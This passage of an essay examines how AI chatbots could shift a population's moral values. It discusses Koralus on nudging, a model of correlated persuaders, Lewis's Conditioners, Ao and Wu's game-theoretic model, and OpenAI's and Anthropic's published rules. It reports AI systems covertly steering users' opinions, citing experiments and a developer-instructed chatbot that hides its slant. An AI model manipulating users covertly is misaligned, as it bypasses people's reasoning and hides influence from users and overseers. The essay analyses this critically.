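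Koralus fears that nudging on this scale could become "soft totalitarianism", mainly because it would impair learning. Market prices and scientific knowledge come from many people who try things, see what happens and correct one another. Koralus thinks this ability to correct mistakes matters more than whether a particular choice is right today. For example, automatic enrolment in a pension that invests in index funds may suit most workers now, but workers who never had to think about pensions may cope badly when conditions change. An AI system that filtered people's options using a fixed view of what is good for them would give them fewer chances to discover that the view is wrong.

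The comparison with markets and science is weaker for moral questions. A shop that charges too much loses customers, but slaveholding societies lasted for thousands of years without a similar correction. Central steering could remove a means of correcting moral errors, though one that has never worked quickly. Koralus also mentions research that found no evidence that nudging works after correcting for publication bias. If ordinary nudges hardly work, nudging on a larger scale is less alarming, though a conversation can influence people much more than a default option can.

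Koralus wants AI systems to act like good philosophy tutors, who make sure that students have considered the main questions about a subject but leave the conclusion to them. On his account, a changed view is still the user's own if it would survive the questions that the user ought to consider. He grants that a tutor's own opinions influence the choice of questions. Teng and colleagues' chatbot also used questions, but to push users covertly. Koralus accepts that questions can manipulate people, so he requires the system to aim at helping users test their views, though users can't easily check whether it has that aim.

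### Why a common source matters

Suppose 100 persuaders each reach a different 1% of the public and move those people by 0.03 standard deviations, close to the effect of eight weeks of covert AI persuasion in the experiment by Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla. Each persuader tosses a coin to choose its direction.

If 100 persuaders each reach 1% of the public and push each person's view by 0.03 in a direction set by a coin toss, each persuader moves the national average by 0.0003. Most of these shifts cancel out. The difference between heads and tails in 100 tosses is typically about √100, or 10, so the typical net shift is 10 × 0.0003 = 0.003. A single persuader who reaches everyone with the same size of push moves the average by 0.03, ten times as much.

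Real persuaders are, one hopes, right more than half the time. If each has a 70% chance of pushing towards the truth, the expected shift is (0.7 − 0.3) × 0.03 = 0.012 in the right direction, whether there are 100 persuaders or one. With 100 independent persuaders, the chance that most of them are wrong is less than one in 10,000. With a single persuader, the whole public has a 30% chance of moving the wrong way. Having many sources therefore makes a large error much less likely, although it does not improve the average result.

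This protection disappears if the persuaders copy one another, as eugenicists did, or are usually wrong. Let *d* be the size of each push, *n* the number of persuaders, and *r* the correlation between the directions that any two of them choose. If they push each way equally often, then:

Typical net shift = *d* × √(1/*n* + (1 − 1/*n*)*r*)

With 100 persuaders and a correlation of only 0.25, the typical shift is about 0.015, half the shift from the single persuader. Having chatbots from several companies to choose from therefore helps only to the extent that they differ, and Koralus points out that models trained on the same data may behave very similarly.

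Defenders of AI influence can reply that churches, schools and broadcasters also reached whole populations. The medieval Church taught the ban on usury across western Europe, and a national curriculum gives millions of children the same lessons. But those institutions worked through thousands of priests and teachers, some of whom disagreed with what they were supposed to teach, as many American Methodist leaders did. Copies of one model do not differ in this way. The precedent is also not very reassuring, because a church with great reach can keep an error going for a long time, as the Holy Office did when it was still approving some sales of slaves in 1866.

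A stronger reply is that the measured effects of covert persuasion are small. Eight weeks of it shifted opinion by the equivalent of about one percentage point. In a country of 200 million adults, that is two million people, which could decide a close referendum but would not overturn a sacred value. Support for same-sex marriage rose 44 points in 26 years. If every eight weeks of persuasion added another point, a rise that large would take about seven years, but there is no evidence that the effects add up this way, and the effects of single conversations mostly faded within a year. When the persuasion has a common source, no opposing push cancels the effect, but the effect is still small.

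### Speed and reversal

The British campaign against slavery took 46 years to get from its first committee to the emancipation act. Such a delay can give opponents time to find flaws in a proposed change, but this one also prolonged slavery, and a similar delay did not stop eugenics.

A company can give a new model to all its users within days, but the eight-week experiment found that people's opinions change more slowly. The greater danger is therefore that a slant will spread before anyone outside the company notices it, rather than that a society will change its values overnight.

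Companies can withdraw a model quickly too. In June 2025 OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, withdrew a version of its o4-mini model less than a week after releasing it, according to the company's *Model Release Notes*. By comparison, repealing Prohibition took almost 14 years. But OpenAI acted because its automated monitoring had detected more flagged content, and such monitoring might miss a slight moral slant. Withdrawing a model also does not restore its users' earlier opinions, and value lock-in could begin if the next model were trained on what those users then wrote.

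### C. S. Lewis on shaping later generations

In *The Abolition of Man* (1943), C. S. Lewis argued that humanity's power over nature is "a power exercised by some men over other men". Radio serves its listeners but also makes them targets for propaganda. Each generation likewise limits what the next can do and rebels against what it inherited. Lewis imagined a generation that used eugenics and scientific education to give its descendants whatever values it liked. This apparent triumph of human power would leave everyone born later with less power, because a few "Conditioners" would have decided what they could want.

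Lewis accepted moral education. He thought teachers in the past had passed on a morality that they had received themselves and had to obey. The Conditioners would instead decide which values people should have, including whether to keep the old ones. They could not appeal to duty or the good of humanity, since those are among the values they would be choosing. Lewis concluded that they would have only their own impulses to guide them, so the supposed conquest of nature would end with natural impulses ruling everyone.

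This conclusion depends on the Conditioners standing outside all morality. Developers who trained a model to encourage kindness would be acting on a value they already share with most of their users. Lewis also thought moral progress was possible within a tradition. He considered the move from "do not do to others what you would not like" to "do as you would be done by" a real advance, because anyone who accepted the first rule could see the point of the second. A Catholic who says the condemnation of slavery follows from human dignity is making the same kind of claim. Lewis's argument is therefore a stronger objection to replacing people's values than to helping people extend them.

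No AI system has anything like the power Lewis imagined. But he was right to worry most about the young because, as Saghai's account of nudges implies, they are the least able to notice when they are being influenced. In December 2025, OpenAI added principles for users aged 13 to 17. Its summary of these principles covers dangers such as self-harm and substance misuse but does not mention moral influence.

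### A model in which moral AI undermines itself

AI could also change a population's values without persuading anyone. Ao and Wu (2026), in *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand*, study AI agents that act on people's behalf. In their mathematical model, people meet in random pairs and each either cooperates or defects, which means taking advantage of the other. In their numerical example, one person's material payoffs are:

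| | The other person cooperates | The other person defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Defect | 5 | 1 |

Selfish people care only about these payoffs, so they always defect. Conditional cooperators get an extra 3 points of satisfaction when both sides cooperate, so mutual cooperation is worth 6 to them. They prefer to cooperate if they expect at least half of the people they meet to cooperate. Nobody can tell which type anyone else is. If 40% of the population are conditional cooperators, they can't expect enough cooperation, so everyone defects and earns 1.

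Now suppose people can choose a "moral AI" that cannot defect, and others can see who uses it. A conditional cooperator who meets a user of this AI can safely cooperate. With the payoffs above, 70% of the conditional cooperators adopt it, and cooperation appears where there had been none. But selfish people keep an unrestricted AI and exploit the adopters, who cannot defect. Selfish people earn 2.12 on average, while conditional cooperators earn 1.31.

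Both groups are better off than before, but the model assumes that the type with the higher material payoff becomes more common over time. The share of conditional cooperators therefore falls from 40% towards about 17%. At that point nobody wants the moral AI and everyone defects again, as they did at the start, but fewer people are now willing to cooperate.

Earlier work by the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks suggested that AI systems with moral limits might lose out because the limits are a handicap. In Ao and Wu's model, the limits are useful, but demand for them falls because they invite exploitation. The result holds under small changes to the assumptions. The decline can stop earlier if people sometimes fail to see which AI the other side uses. It can go further if the moral AI occasionally lets its user defect, because the AI then stays attractive for longer.

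Letting people refuse to deal with one another makes a bigger difference. Everyone may then adopt the moral AI and turn away anyone who does not. If that happens, both types earn 3 and the decline stops. Other outcomes in which selfish people do better are still possible. Past reformers used refusal in a similar way, in the sugar boycott and the Chinese societies against foot-binding.

The model is not based on data, and it does not describe people changing their minds. Values also spread through parents, teachers and friends, not only through imitation of whoever earns the most. The model still gives a reason to judge an AI system by more than the behaviour it produces, because a system could make people act better for years while reducing the number who would act well without it.

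### Leaving the field to others

If careful developers stop their systems from influencing moral views, users will still hear from advertisers, political campaigns and less careful developers. This is a good reason for systems to keep discussing moral questions, since a user who has just read a misleading case for some practice needs to hear the other side. But it does little to justify steering users toward particular views, because any company, including one with worse values, could say that it must push its own opinions before its rivals push theirs. Each new persuader would then give the others another reason to join in.

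OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, takes a similar position. It calls refusing to discuss a polarising topic "itself a form of agenda", because silence implicitly supports the status quo. It also forbids models to steer users in pursuit of an agenda of their own, including by manipulation, hiding relevant facts or "selective emphasis or omission of certain viewpoints". Steering the man with the donor form without telling him would break this rule.

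### What developers' rules allow

By default, a model that follows OpenAI's Model Spec gives background and a range of views on moral questions such as euthanasia, without taking a side. The stated aim is "to assist humanity, not to shape it". *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that if OpenAI's models chose which instructions to obey according to the company's view of what is good for society, OpenAI would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

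OpenAI can't avoid moral judgement entirely. Under its rules, models should say clearly that slavery and genocide are wrong because they violate fundamental human rights. Most people will agree, but somebody had to decide that slavery belongs in this category and euthanasia does not. A company writing such rules in 1750 might have treated slavery as a contested question. The rules also require models to give each view attention in proportion to its acceptance and the evidence for it. This limits the attention given to fringe claims, but it could also give little space to a minority that is right, as Kenward and Sinclair feared.

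Users can ask an AI model to persuade them. The first version of OpenAI's rules for its models, announced in 2024 in *Introducing the Model Spec*, told them not to try to change anyone's mind. The 2025 version treats refusal as a mistake when a user who dislikes taxes asks the model to change their view. It is stricter about politics, where models may write general arguments but may not tailor them to a particular person or group. For example, if a 41-year-old father of two daughters asks a model to argue him out of voting for a candidate, it should offer general arguments and neutral information on subjects that interest him. Otherwise, anyone could get tailored propaganda by pretending to be the person they wanted to influence.

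The largest gap in OpenAI's rules on steering concerns other companies that build products on its models. These companies may instruct a model to argue for one side, and OpenAI acknowledges that users might not know. A donation charity could therefore run a chatbot that favours donation without telling its users, although OpenAI's separate usage policies forbid some kinds of deception. OpenAI promises never to use hidden instructions to deliberately compromise objectivity in ChatGPT itself. It revised the *Model Spec* in December 2025 and August 2026, and the release notes list no change to the rules on steering.

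Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, also asks Claude to give balanced information on contested questions and not to volunteer opinions on divisive political issues. It rules out techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses or bypass a person's reason. It adds that if Claude is influencing someone in a way it "wouldn't be comfortable disclosing", something has probably gone wrong. The constitution also acknowledges the problem of a common source: all copies of a model have the same weights, so their choices are highly correlated and consistent mistakes compound.

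Anthropic leaves more room than OpenAI for a model to contribute to moral change. It hopes that if Claude comes to see some moral questions more clearly than people do, Claude will use legitimate argument to help them understand those questions better. This is closer to challenging users openly than to answering only when they ask. Anthropic still rules out steering people without their knowledge, and it wants Claude to behave conventionally even when its reasoning reaches an unusual conclusion.

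Publishing such rules restores some of the visibility that private conversations lack, because critics can read them and test whether models follow them. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models from six companies. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 followed its developer's rules 79% of the time on average, but scored lower on avoiding political manipulation. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 84% on an earlier version of the company's constitution. Both companies have since replaced these models. A test of individual answers could also easily miss a slight slant that appears only across millions of conversations.
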